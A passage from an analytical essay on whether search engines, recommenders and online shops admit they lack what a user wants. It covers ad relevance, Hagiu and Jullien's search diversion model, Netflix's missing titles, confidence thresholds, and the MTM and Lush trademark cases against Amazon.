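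Even a 20% fall in visits would not have cancelled the revenue gain from the Bing bug. If revenue per user rises by 30% and visits then fall by 20%, the company still earns about 4% more (1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04). This is not a forecast, because the two experiments made results worse to different degrees, but it shows that poor results can still be profitable when users return less often.

### What users learn from bad ads

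Users can also punish a company without leaving it. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang studied users' long-term reactions to search ads. In one of their methods, two groups of users first see different ads, then both see the same ads. If one group still clicks less, the difference comes from what its members learned from the earlier ads.

People who had seen or clicked on poor ads became less inclined to click on ads in general, a tendency the paper calls "ads blindness". Good ads had the opposite effect. Google used these findings to halve the ad load on its mobile search pages. The paper argues that showing fewer ads can leave long-term revenue unchanged or raise it.

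In the invented example above, revenue per query stayed at 5.9 cents for as long as the results were bad. Google's findings suggest that revenue per query would decline if the extra clicks led people to disappointing pages. These findings are Google's account of its own business, but it had a financial reason to get them right, and it acted on them.

### Amazon and the "defects" allegation

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon for illegal monopolisation in 2023. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon knowingly made its search results worse to earn more from ads. According to the complaint, Amazon used the word "defects" for ads with little or no relevance to a shopper's search, and Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told executives at a key meeting to "[a]ccept more defects" so that Amazon could show more ads.

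According to the complaint, an Amazon executive collected and circulated examples of irrelevant ads. A search for "Seahawks t-shirt" showed an ad for a Los Angeles Lakers T-shirt, and a search for "water bottles" returned buck urine in the first sponsored slot.

The FTC also says that in Amazon's internal experiments, profits rose even when the rate of defects increased, although the public version of the complaint redacts both numbers. An internal study allegedly found that more advertising reduced purchase rates and made shoppers more likely to abandon a search. The complaint says Amazon's engineers detected a small short-term decline in the number of customers who bought something, but the team concluded that ad revenue "vastly outweighed" the harm in the short term.

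If this account is accurate, Amazon understood the trade-off better than Bing's executives did. It measured the lost sales and decided the ads were worth more. The FTC says Amazon added a "cost of defect" to its ad auction, which would keep out irrelevant ads unless the advertiser paid enough. Amazon's executives allegedly rejected stricter limits based on relevance.

The FTC argues that only a company with monopoly power could worsen its service in this way and still profit, because shoppers would otherwise leave. However, Bing's revenue rose when the bug made its results worse, even though it had a much larger rival in Google. A short-term gain is therefore weak evidence of monopoly. A lasting gain would be stronger evidence, and the FTC points out that Amazon's sales kept growing at double-digit rates. But those sales might have grown even faster with better search results.

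Amazon publicly defended its ads in response to a different lawsuit. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused the company of secretly overcharging advertisers in its auctions. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the suit as a consumer protection case, not an antitrust one. Amazon (2026) replied that it had "meaningfully improved ad relevancy". It said that conversion rates for its search ads grew by 24% from 2021 to 2025, while the average price of a click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024.

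This only partly answers the older allegation. A conversion rate is normally the share of clicks that lead to a purchase, so an irrelevant ad that nobody clicks does not lower it. The ads may also have improved after the events in the complaint.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge John Chun let the FTC's case proceed and threw out a few of the states' claims. The trial was then due in October 2026, but MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* reports that it was moved to March 29, 2027. Both sides filed their final pretrial answers on November 25, 2026, and further replies are due on December 23, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*. The trial date could move again. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether to keep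 it.

Even a verdict may not settle the dispute over defects. The FTC mainly accuses Amazon of illegally penalizing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and pressuring sellers to use its delivery service. It cites the irrelevant ads as evidence of Amazon's market power, so the judge could rule for either side on other grounds.

### The economics of sending people the wrong way

Economists had a theory of this behaviour well before the lawsuit. Hagiu and Jullien set it out in a 2007 working paper, *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, followed by a journal version in 2011. An intermediary diverts search when it makes people search more than they would like. Hagiu and Jullien's examples include supermarkets that put milk and bread at the back of the shop, and fashion magazines that bury the table of contents among advertisements.

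Their basic model has one intermediary, such as a shopping site, and two shops. Each shopper prefers one of the shops, but before the visit only the site knows which one. Visiting the preferred shop is worth *H* to the shopper, and visiting the other is worth a smaller amount, *L*. Every visit also takes some effort, *c*, which varies from shopper to shopper. The site earns money whenever someone visits either shop.

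The site chooses *q*, the probability that it sends a shopper to the preferred shop first. If *q* is 1, there is no diversion. If *q* is lower, some shoppers go to the wrong shop first and then have to make a second visit. The site announces *q* in advance, and people stay away if using the site is not worth the expected effort. Shoppers use it only if

*c* ≤ (*H* + (1 − *q*)*L*) ÷ (2 − *q*).

The right-hand side falls as *q* falls, so diversion drives away the people who find searching most tedious. The site must weigh this loss against the money it earns from extra visits to the wrong shop.

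An example shows when diversion pays. Suppose 100 shoppers all prefer shop A, with *H* = 0.8 and *L* = 0.2, and the effort of a visit, *c*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With accurate directions, 80 people use the site. The 20 for whom a visit takes the least effort go to both shops, because even shop B is worth the effort to them, and the other 60 visit only A. If the site sends half of its users to B first, the limit on *c* drops from 0.8 to 0.6, so only 60 people use it. The same 20 visit both shops. Of the other 40, half go straight to A and half visit B first.

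| | Accurate directions (*q* = 1) | Half sent to B first (*q* = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the site | 80 | 60 |
| Visits to A, the preferred shop | 80 | 60 |
| Visits to B | 20 | 40 |
| Revenue if A pays $1 per visit and B pays $2 | $120 | $140 |
| Revenue if A pays $2 per visit and B pays $1 | $180 | $160 |

Diversion pays in this example only if the site earns more from the shop that people do not want. The general condition also depends on how search costs are distributed. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of shoppers whose cost is at most *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be the density of shoppers at exactly that cost. Some diversion is profitable if

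(revenue per visit to the preferred shop) ÷ (revenue per visit to the other shop) < [*F*(*H*) − *F*(*L*)] ÷ [(*H* − *L*) × *f*(*H*)].

The top of the right-hand fraction counts the shoppers who would visit only their preferred shop if the directions were accurate, so the site can push them into an extra visit. The bottom reflects how many would give up on the site. When costs are spread evenly, the fraction equals 1, so the result in the example depends on which shop pays more. If few people are close to giving up, the site may profit from diversion even when the preferred shop pays better.

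In this basic model, shoppers are always best off with no diversion. Society as a whole may still gain from some diversion, because the shops profit from the extra visits. Hagiu and Jullien also identify a second motive for diversion, which is to push shops' prices down. A shop that receives more half-interested visitors may have to cut its prices to win them over, and lower prices can attract more people to the site.

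### When competition and repeat visits help

Competition does not always stop diversion. Hagiu and Jullien sketch two extreme cases. If both shops are available through two rival sites and each shopper uses only one site, the sites compete for shoppers and diversion disappears. But if each shop joins only one site and shoppers can easily use both, the sites compete for shops. Because shops generally benefit from some diversion, diversion can persist and may even be worse than under a monopoly. Hagiu and Jullien present this as a simple extension, not a full analysis.

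In a later paper, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) find that platforms have weaker incentives to divert consumers if they charge them for access. Diversion wastes consumers' time and makes them less willing to pay the fee, so diverting them reduces the platform's fee revenue.

The model has no repeat visits, and Hagiu and Jullien leave for future research the case in which people must judge *q* from experience. This is a large gap, because few websites disclose how often they misdirect people. If shoppers cannot observe *q*, the site always has an incentive to divert more of them than it promised. Hagiu and Jullien show that, because sensible shoppers expect this, the site cannot sustain directions more accurate than a coin toss.

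People who remember bad results can come back less often, which limits what a company gains from showing them. The Microsoft experiment suggests that people do come back less often, but that the change is slow and mainly follows plainly bad results. The risk of losing users should therefore restrain a company most when people use the product often, can recognise a bad result and have a good alternative.

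### When the thing people want is missing

In all these cases, better results were generally available. The page people wanted for "yahoo email" existed, and the other ranking put it first. In Hagiu and Jullien's model, the preferred shop is always open, so diversion takes up the shopper's time but doesn't prevent the purchase. The FTC accuses Amazon of displacing better products with irrelevant ads, not of concealing that it lacks an item.

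The model still gives a hint about sites that hide a shop's absence. If shop A is not on the site, accurate directions earn nothing from A and any income from B is a gain, so the short-term case for sending people to B is stronger than in ordinary diversion. But the site could still earn money from shoppers who are happy with B by offering it as a labelled substitute. Hiding A's absence therefore earns extra money only from people who would have left had they known.

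Those people may also raise engagement metrics by continuing to search, as Bing's users did during the bug. But the penalty may be weaker, because someone who searches for "yahoo email" knows the right page exists and can blame the search engine for missing it, whereas a shopper who never learns that Amazon doesn't sell MTM watches may blame their own wording.

A standard A/B test could easily miss the long-term harm, because searches for any particular missing item are rare. If 1% of users run such a search during the test and then visit 10% less often, average visits across all users fall by only 0.1%. Song and colleagues needed 2.2 million users to detect a drop of about 0.3% in active days. Detecting a 0.1% drop equally clearly would take about ten times as many users, because statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

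A company can avoid this problem by looking only at the people affected, as Song and colleagues did with their 450 queries. To test a notice that says "we don't have it", the company could include only people who search for something it does not have, and compare how often they return over the following months with and without the notice. eBay's purchase figures cannot replace such a test because they cover only the visit in which the search failed.

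## Can a recommender say it has nothing suitable?

Most recommenders never report that they have nothing suitable, because they fill a set number of places on the screen with whatever ranks highest. Netflix has a related problem when someone searches for a film it does not stream. Advertising systems are an exception, because they often show no ads.

### Filling the slots

A typical recommender picks candidates from the catalogue, scores each for how well it should suit the user, and ranks them by score. The page then shows enough of the top items to fill its slots. Netflix's home page arranges titles in rows, and most users engage with the first five titles in the first five rows, a block of 25, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). Netflix had about 7,000 titles in the US in October 2025, so it can always fill that block, even for someone who would enjoy none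 of the titles in it.

A recommender's scores often don't show whether any item is suitable because, as with vector search, no particular score means "good". *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) describes a way to convert such scores into the probability that the user will like each item. In its case study, one user had high probabilities for all of their top five items, while another had low probabilities for all five. An ordinary recommender would show five items to both users, but the paper suggests asking the second for more feedback instead.

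A page can be good even if each item on it has a low probability of appealing to the viewer. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation*, point out that people click on so few recommendations that well-calibrated scores would all be close to zero. Suppose each of 25 titles independently has a 4% chance of appealing to a viewer. The chance that at least one appeals is 1 − 0.96<sup>25</sup>, or about 64%, so the page is reasonable. At 0.4% per title, the chance is below 10%. A system that only scores titles one at a time therefore can't judge that it has nothing suitable, because that requires assessing the whole page.

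The system also needs a measure of how reliable its estimates are. *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions* (Knyazev and Oosterhuis, 2023) reports that most recommenders give no indication of confidence because the existing methods are inaccurate, complex or slow. The paper's method predicts a beta distribution, a curve over the range of possible preferences, instead of a single number.

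Two such curves can both average 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 but differ in width. The curve with parameters 2 and 8 has a standard deviation of 0.12, while the one with parameters 20 and 80 has a standard deviation of 0.04. The wide curve means the system has little information about the viewer, so the honest message is "we don't know your taste yet". If the curves are narrow and low for every title, the system can fairly say "we have nothing you would like". A score of 0.2 alone does not show which message is right.

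### Netflix's three problems

When someone searches for a particular title, it is much clearer whether the service has what they want. About 75% of Netflix searches in 2019 were attempts to find a video by its title, according to Lamkhede and Das. Netflix estimated that at least 13% of all searches were for videos it did not have. If all of those were title searches, then about one title search in six was for a missing video. Lamkhede and Das do not explain how Netflix made the 13% estimate, but they do say that licensing limits what Netflix can stream in each country, and that even long-standing subscribers do not know what is missing.

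Lamkhede and Das divide the task into detecting such a search, deciding whether and how to tell the user, and choosing substitutes.

Detection is difficult partly because Netflix updates the results after every keystroke. A notice could appear halfway through a word and vanish at the next letter, and the software often can't distinguish a misspelled query from an unfinished one. Titles also vary by language. Netflix released *La Casa de Papel* in English as *Money Heist*, but the original name became so popular that people searched for that too. If the system failed to connect the two names, they could see a notice that Netflix lacked a series it was streaming.

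Netflix can learn that two titles are similar when the same people play both, but it has no such data for a title it does not offer, which makes substitutes hard to choose. Comparing descriptions, such as genre and cast, works less well. *Game of Thrones* and *Breaking Bad* may have dissimilar descriptions, yet either could satisfy someone who wants a series to watch for hours. Recommendations from the user's home page do not solve the problem either, because they ignore the search and may distract from it.

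Lamkhede and Das left open whether and how Netflix should tell users that it doesn't have a title, even when it knows exactly which title they want. They did not know how such a notice would affect users' view of the service, and they report no experiment on it. They write that Netflix "ha[s] to provide" recommendations so that nobody hits a dead end, but they treat telling the user as optional.

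They do not say what they feared, but they may have worried that notices would keep reminding paying customers of gaps in the catalogue. If 13% of searches produced a notice, someone who searches ten times a month would see more than one a month on average.

### What Netflix has said since

*Recommendations and Results Organization in Netflix Search* (2021), a talk that Lamkhede submitted, continued the work on substitutes. According to its abstract, search should go beyond keyword matches and use the methods behind the home page. The abstract does not mention telling users that a title is missing.

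Netflix's help page *Can't find a TV show or movie* lists general reasons why a title may not appear and links to a form for requesting titles. Users have to work out which reason applies to the film they want, and the page does not describe what the search screen shows them.

The notice "We don't have this film" would be false in some of the listed cases. Netflix may have a film but leave it out of the results because its maturity rating is too high for the profile, or because it is not available in the profile's language. "This profile can't play this film" would be accurate, although a parent may prefer that a child not see even that.

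Failing to tell users that a title is unavailable can also harm their opinion of a service. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020), a study of app reviews, describes complaints that Netflix's search returned only "irrelevant results". The reviewers may have been looking for titles that Netflix lacked and mistaken a gap in the catalogue for a broken search engine, but the reviews do not establish this. People who write reviews may also not be typical users. Still, the complaints suggest that Netflix should compare any harm from telling users it lacks a title with the harm from showing them substitutes without explanation.

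### Ad systems that show nothing

Designers of ad systems accepted empty results much earlier. *To swing or not to swing* (Broder, Ciaramita and colleagues, 2008) contrasts advertising with ordinary search, which returns something whenever any document shares words with the query. An ad system may return nothing, and sometimes should, because irrelevant ads annoy people and earn no money. According to *Computational Advertising* (2013), University of Washington lecture slides that include material from Yahoo, roughly half of queries have no ads.

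Broder and colleagues compared two ways to decide. The simpler one sets a minimum relevance score and drops every ad below it. This has the same weakness as a fixed cutoff in vector search. The other method judges the candidate ads as a group. In a related patent application, Gabrilovich, Plachouras and colleagues (2009), in *Systems and Methods for Predicting a Degree of Relevance*, describe how it works:

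1. People look at sets of ads alongside a query or web page and label each set as relevant or not.
2. Software measures features of each set, such as the words it shares with the query, the advertisers' bids and how closely the ads relate to each other.
3. A model learns to predict the labels from these features.
4. When a new query arrives, the system collects candidate ads and the model scores the set. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system serves one or more of the ads. Otherwise it serves none.

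One of the features is entropy, which measures how widely the ads spread across different topics or terms:

*H* = −Σ *θ<sub>w</sub>* log *θ<sub>w</sub>*,

where *θ<sub>w</sub>* is the share of term *w* in the set. If five ads all use only the term "cars", the entropy is 0. If they are about a cat, a dog, a rabbit, a turtle and a fish, each term has a share of one fifth and the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3. A scattered set like this suggests that the system has not worked out what the user wants.

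A focused set of ads can still be wrong. In the patent application's example, discount suitcase ads would be inappropriate next to a news story about drugs found in a suitcase. Five suitcase ads would have low entropy and share a word with the story, so the model has to combine many clues, and it may still make mistakes.

Broder and colleagues tested their methods against more than 28,000 judgements by human editors and found that the methods could predict when to show ads. The test measured agreement with editors, not the effect on users or revenue. The Washington slides give commercial figures for a later filter by Hillard and colleagues, which used past clicks to judge relevance. Ads per query fell by 12% and the click-through rate rose by 10%, so total clicks stayed about the same (0.88 × 1.10 ≈ 0.97). Advertisers typically pay for text ads by the click, so the search engine gave up little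 revenue.

In *Learning to Advertise*, Wang, Li and Tang (2011) studied a month of logs from the Chinese search engine Sogou and found that as they removed more ads, the click-through rate rose but total clicks fell. They considered a yes-or-no decision about showing ads too crude and proposed choosing the number of ads for each query. Their algorithm goes down the ranked list and stops when the predicted clicks are spread over enough different ads.

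That rule can shorten a list but never empty it, because it adds an ad before checking whether to stop. It also counts only ads that the model predicts someone will click. If the model predicts no clicks on any of them, the count stays at zero and the algorithm, as printed, shows every ad, although a system with nothing suitable should show none.

An ad system can show no ads because the ordinary search results still fill the page, whereas a home page without recommendations would be blank. A search engine paid by the click also has a reason to leave out ads that nobody will click, although this may not be enough. According to the FTC, Amazon accepted more irrelevant ads because they raised its profits. Even Yahoo's patent application lists alternatives to leaving the space empty, such as charging advertisers less for poorly matched ads or showing a general banner.

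### Recommenders that hold back

Some recommenders now withhold low-confidence suggestions. *DevPiolt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the Xiaomi Home app that suggests actions for household devices, such as closing the bedroom curtains at night. The recommender measures its confidence as a weighted average of the probabilities its model gives to the device, the setting and the value. It shows the suggestion only if this average exceeds a threshold, normally 0.7. The threshold is 10% lower for harder predictions, such as an exact temperature.

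As the researchers raised the threshold from 0 to 1, the app showed a smaller share of its suggestions and users accepted a larger share of those they saw. The researchers chose 0.7 as a compromise. The system served 255,000 users a day, and online tests showed a 29.1% rise in the acceptance rate. The tests covered the whole system, including a newly trained model, so they do not show how much the threshold contributed. The threshold also did not filter out every poor suggestion. In a sample of 50 suggestions that users disliked, more than 45% of the failures came from unreasonable suggestions or a lack of data on what the user had done before.

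Whether a threshold helps depends on what the confidence score measures. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studies systems that act on a prediction if its confidence is at least *t* and otherwise use a safe default. The accuracy of the predictions they act on is

*SA*(*t*) = E[accuracy | confidence ≥ *t*].

Raising *t* never reduces this accuracy if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where predictions are more accurate, on average, than those made with higher confidence.

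For example, suppose a system makes 100 recommendations. It is right on 12 of the 40 it makes with low confidence, 21 of the 30 with medium confidence, and only 18 of the 30 with high confidence. Acting on all 100 gives an accuracy of 51%. Dropping the low-confidence group raises it to 65% (39 out of 60), but dropping the medium group as well lowers it to 60%.

Doku looked for such reversals in film ratings, shopping data and hospital records. Holding back worked well when the uncertainty came from missing data, as with a new user, but poorly when tastes had changed over time. If the system based its confidence on the number of past ratings, raising the threshold reduced accuracy as often as holding back at random did. A viewer with hundreds of old ratings can look easy to predict even if their tastes have since changed. Confidence measures based on recent behaviour, or on disagreement between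 several models, reduced the reversals from three to one or two.

Fan and colleagues include confidence in the training of a recommender that uses a language model to generate suggestions. A correct suggestion earns a reward of 1. The wrong suggestions in a batch share a total penalty of 1 in proportion to the probability the model gave each, so more confident errors receive larger penalties. The model also learns to rate each suggestion as high or low confidence, and the system can use these ratings to cut weak items from the end of a list. But the training aims to put the ratings in the right order, not to make them match how often suggestions succeed. A service could use them to drop the least promising tenth of its suggestions, but not to establish that nothing in the catalogue suits a user.

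None of these systems has to tell the user that it has nothing suitable. Xiaomi's app makes no suggestion, which is harmless because the user didn't ask for one. Doku's examples of a safe default include a list of popular items, which would keep the page full. But someone who types the name of a film is asking a question, and neither an empty page nor a list of popular films answers it.

### Testing a notice on Netflix

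The argument for offering substitutes is that many searches are less specific than they look. Lamkhede and Das describe some people who want one particular title, others who search for an actress and would watch any of her films, and others who type something as broad as "horror movies". A good recommendation answers the last two kinds of search. Netflix also has a business reason to recommend titles on the search page, because more than 20% of the viewing of titles new to the viewer came through search.

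Some people who want one title will happily watch another, like those who searched for "sharks" and played *Piranha*. Lamkhede and Das do not say how many did so. A play also doesn't show that the viewer was content, because subscribers pay nothing extra to start a film. Someone might give up on *Piranha* after ten minutes and rent *Jaws* elsewhere. The example supports showing *Piranha*, which Netflix could do with or without a notice that *Jaws* is unavailable. The notice would do harm if it put people off a substitute they would have enjoyed, which could be tested in an experiment.

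Such an experiment would have to show both groups the same substitutes in the same order, with the notice as the only difference. Netflix would need to run its detection software for both groups, so that it compares people who searched for the same kinds of missing titles. It should also assign accounts rather than single searches to each group, because a notice may change how someone searches the following week. These searches are common on Netflix, so finding enough participants should be easier than in a shop where few people look for missing items.

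Clicks and plays would not be enough to judge the result. The test would also have to measure:

- whether users know afterwards that Netflix lacks the title, which a short survey could establish
- how often they search for the same title again
- whether they finish the substitute and are glad they watched it
- how their opinion of the catalogue and of the search engine changes over several months
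- how many notices are wrong
- how many people cancel their subscriptions.

Cancellations would be the hardest to interpret. A person who joined to watch one series might cancel if told that Netflix doesn't have it, but pay for another month if the search page only lists similar shows. Netflix would count telling them as a failure, even though it saved them a month's fee.

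## Must a shop say that it does not stock what was asked for?

A shop usually doesn't have to say that it does not stock an item. Trademark law in the US, the EU and the UK can make silence risky for the shop, because shoppers may mistake the substitutes for the brand they wanted, but it gives shoppers no right to be told that an item is missing. Consumer law comes closer to requiring disclosure, since it can treat leaving out important information as misleading. Two lawsuits against Amazon had similar facts but opposite results.

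### One search on three sites

In the MTM watch case, Judge Carlos Bea, one of the three judges who heard the appeal, compared Amazon's page with those of two other shops that did not stock the watch. Overstock's page read, "Sorry, your search: 'mtm special ops' returned no results." Buy.com's page showed "0 results found" and a prompt to try again. According to the Ninth Circuit's first opinion in the case, both sites then listed competing products, so they offered substitutes and labelled them as such.

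Amazon's page displayed the search phrase in the search box, in quotation marks below the box, and in a suggested search for "mtm special ops watch", followed by the ten results. Some of these came from Behavior Based Search. If enough people who search for one thing go on to view or buy another, Amazon shows the second thing to later searchers, even if the two have no obvious connection. Amazon mixed these items with ordinary word matches and did not mark which were which.

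MTM sued under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, which forbids using a brand's mark in a way likely to confuse people about who makes a product or which companies are connected. The trial court ruled for Amazon without a trial, which US courts may do only when the parties have no real dispute about an important fact. MTM appealed.

### July 2015: a question for a jury

On July 6, 2015, the judges sided with MTM by two to one, ruling that a jury should decide whether Amazon had infringed the trademark.

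Bea's opinion relied on a doctrine called initial interest confusion, which covers confusion that draws a shopper to a competitor's product, even if it clears up before the shopper pays. Someone who sees Luminox watches under the words "mtm special ops" might think that Luminox had bought MTM, and take a closer look. Companies often make or sell products under another brand name, as Honda does with Acura luxury cars and Timex does with Versace watches.

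Bea also thought a jury could treat Amazon's silence as evidence against it. Customers and vendors had complained that they did not understand the results for products Amazon lacked, and Amazon had not explained them. One employee had noted that an explanation might draw unwanted scrutiny. That remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because the employee was worried about explaining how the search worked, and Amazon could have said "We do not sell MTM watches" without doing so.

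Judge Barry Silverman dissented, citing a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which a customer at a diner orders a Coke and John Belushi answers, "No Coke. Pepsi." Silverman asked whether anyone would seriously say that the diner had violated Coke's trademark. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Coke, Pepsi* (2015) reprints this passage alongside Bea's reply in a footnote that "unlike Belushi's 'No Coke,' Amazon does not say 'No MTM.'" Bea's argument is stronger, because Belushi's customer learns that there is no Coke before hearing about the Pepsi. Overstock's customers likewise learned first that it did not have the watch.

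The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The Ninth Circuit Considers Trademark Liability in the Internet Search Context* (2015) warned that the ruling could reach well beyond watches and expose online retailers to liability if their search results did not make clear whether they sold the requested brand or only comparable goods.

### October 2015: clear labels are enough

The ruling lasted three and a half months. Amazon asked for a rehearing. Outside groups including Google, eBay and the consumer organisation Public Citizen filed briefs, and several questioned whether initial interest confusion made sense on the internet. On October 21 the judges withdrew the July opinion and ruled for Amazon, again by two to one. Judge Gordon Quist had changed sides, and Silverman now wrote for the majority.

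In the new opinion, the judges asked who the typical shopper was and what that person would reasonably believe after seeing the page. The watches cost several hundred dollars, so the judges assumed a careful buyer used to shopping online. Each listing had a photograph and gave the maker's name twice, and none carried MTM's name. Two of the results were books, one of them a novel called *The Moses Expedition*, so shoppers could see that not every result was an MTM watch.

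MTM also conceded that it had no evidence of actual confusion. Its president had testified that someone named Eric called Amazon's page "confusing", but nothing showed that Eric was a potential customer.

MTM argued that Amazon had to tell shoppers it did not sell MTM watches before suggesting others. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that the page made clear to "anyone who can read English" that Amazon carried only the brands listed, and it adopted the comparison with the diner.

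That is the weakest step in the opinion. Ten listings show only some of what Amazon sells, so a shopper could still wonder whether a different search would find the watch, especially at a shop that claims to offer "Earth's Biggest Selection". But the ruling does not depend on this step. The judges had to decide whether shoppers were likely to mistake who made the watches, and the labels are good evidence that they were not.

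Bea, now in dissent, objected mainly that judges were doing a jury's job. He argued that the Lanham Act does not limit confusion to the moment of purchase, and that the label "Luminox" does not rule out a link between Luminox and MTM. The majority relied on an earlier case in which search engines had marked adverts as sponsored links, but nothing on Amazon's page set the substitutes apart. Bea accepted that MTM "might well lose" at trial.

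The case was hard to decide without one because the sales data recorded what people bought, while the dispute was about what they believed. People who searched for Luminox were 21 times as likely to buy a Luminox watch as people who searched for MTM. Amazon took this as evidence that MTM's customers were not confused. Bea replied that people naturally buy more of what they search for, and that some people who searched for MTM did buy a competitor's watch the same day. But those buyers may have just liked the other watch.

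MTM asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether a site can offer competing brands without revealing that the shopper's choice is unavailable (Mealey's, 2016). The Court refused in one line on February 29, 2016 (*Multi Time Mach., Inc. v. Amazon.Com, Inc*, 2016). The refusal did not decide who was right, and the October opinion binds only the federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's western states. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Denies Review of Ninth Circuit Decision Finding no Trademark Infringement* (2016) notes that the opinion also leaves open what happens when the labels are less clear or the goods are cheaper, since people take less care over cheap purchases.

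### Lush against Amazon

An English court had already considered a case about cheaper goods. Lush, which makes soaps and bath bombs, kept its products off Amazon's UK site to protect its image as an ethical business. Lush and Cosmetic Warriors, which owned the Lush trademark, sued Amazon in the High Court and largely won in February 2014.

The judge, John Baldwin, applied a test from *Google France*, a ruling by the EU's highest court. As National Law Review's *UK High Court Finds No Infringement in Sponsored Links* (2014) explains, an advert that uses another company's mark infringes it if reasonably attentive internet users cannot tell, or can tell only with difficulty, whether the goods come from the owner of the mark. Baldwin examined several things Amazon had done:

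| Amazon's conduct | Infringement? | Baldwin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bought Google adverts for searches for "lush", with "Lush" in the text | Yes | Shoppers would expect to find Lush soap on Amazon |
| Bought Google adverts for the same searches, without "Lush" in the text | No | Shoppers are used to adverts from competitors and would expect a Lush advert to name Lush |
| Let customers type "lush" into its own search box | No | The customer used the word, not Amazon |
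| Suggested "lush bath bombs" in a drop-down menu, then showed similar products | Yes | The menu told shoppers that Amazon had Lush bath bombs, and nothing corrected this |
| Repeated "lush" above the results, next to related searches such as "lush cosmetics" | Yes | Shoppers would expect those links to lead to Lush products |
| Listed "Lush" in a menu of brands | No | The link led to unrelated products properly sold under that name, such as Lush Hair Extensions |

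Carpmaels & Ransford's *Cosmetic Warriors Ltd and Lush Ltd v Amazon.co.uk Ltd* (2014) reproduces one of the lawful adverts, which offered "Low prices on Bomb Bath" and did not mention Lush. The Law Gazette's *Cosmetic Warriors Ltd and another v Amazon.co.uk Ltd and another* notes that this advert, like the infringing ones, led to a site with no Lush products and no notice saying so. The missing notice therefore did not amount to infringement by itself. It mattered on Amazon's own site because Amazon had first suggested that it sold Lush products.

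The passages in SCL's *Lush v Amazon* (2014) show how much it mattered that Amazon did not tell shoppers it had no Lush products. Amazon argued that shoppers would soon notice that none of the products had the Lush name. Baldwin answered that this relied on "the wit of the consumer to get himself out of the trap". An Amazon search engineer had testified that shoppers would expect the brand they searched for to come first if it was available. Baldwin took this to mean that they would assume the first products were from Lush. The testimony could also have helped Amazon, since an alert shopper who saw another name at the top might conclude that Amazon had no Lush products.

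Amazon could tell customers when a search found nothing. If a customer mistyped "lush" as "lsuh", Amazon said that the search did not match any products and asked, "Did you mean: lush". It then showed "Top Results" for "lush", all from another manufacturer, without telling the customer that it had no Lush cosmetics.

Lush also produced messages from confused customers. Baldwin did not rely on them, because he could not tell how common such confusion was.

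### What Amazon did instead of adding a notice

Amazon and Lush could not agree on what the court should order, so Baldwin gave a second judgment on May 2, 2014 (*Cosmetic Warriors Ltd & Anor v Amazon.co.uk Ltd & Anor*, High Court of Justice). Amazon wanted permission to keep showing competing products to people who searched for Lush, as long as it removed the word "Lush" from certain places. Baldwin refused to approve this in advance, because whether it infringed the trademark would depend on the page. He banned Amazon from infringing the trademark in any way anywhere in the EU.

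Amazon argued that complying would be technically difficult. It said it did not quite know how to stop the page from repeating the search word, and could not report "no results found" because it did sell Lush Hair Extensions. Baldwin accepted that the repeated word posed some difficulty, but noted that Amazon had given no evidence that it could not tell customers the goods were not from Lush. He concluded that Amazon was unwilling to do so "for commercial reasons".

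This is unusually direct support for the idea that a shop may avoid saying it doesn't stock a product for commercial reasons. But Baldwin inferred the motive partly from Amazon's lack of evidence, and the judgment cites no internal document or sales figures showing what a notice would cost.

Lush also asked the court to make Amazon publish a statement headed "Lush Cosmetics are not available on Amazon". Baldwin said that courts could order such a statement in some circumstances, but declined to do so here because Amazon had other ways to avoid infringement. He instead ordered a short notice that Amazon had infringed Lush's trademarks, with a link to the judgment, to appear for a month on the results pages for Lush searches.

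By then Amazon had removed "lush" from its related searches and from many of its drop-down suggestions, and had stopped suggesting it for misspellings in the relevant departments. It had not added anything telling shoppers whose products they were looking at. Trademark law can encourage shops to delete a brand's name because doing so reduces their legal risk. Shoppers no longer see a false suggestion, but they still do not learn that the shop doesn't stock the brand.

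Amazon said in February that it planned to appeal, according to WIPR's *Amazon to appeal against Lush High Court ruling*. Baldwin refused permission in May, but Amazon could still ask the Court of Appeal directly.

### Why the results differ

Both pages repeated the brand's name, suggested a related search containing it and listed other makers' products without a notice that the brand was not stocked. Some facts favoured Amazon more in the American case, because a person choosing a watch for several hundred dollars is likely to read the label, and each label named a maker. Someone buying a bath bomb may take less care, and the products on Amazon looked like Lush's.

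The legal tests probably mattered more. MTM had to show that confusion was probable, so any doubt about what shoppers believed helped Amazon. Under *Google France*, a shop that uses a competitor's mark can infringe it merely by making the origin of the goods hard to work out, so shoppers' doubt about the origin helped Lush. An American court could therefore find the Lush page lawful and an English court could find the MTM page unlawful, even if both agreed about how shoppers behave.

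The courts also differed on the shop's silence. Baldwin thought a shopper whom Amazon had led to expect Lush products needed a correction, while the October opinion treated the list of other brands as the correction.

### Later rulings in Germany

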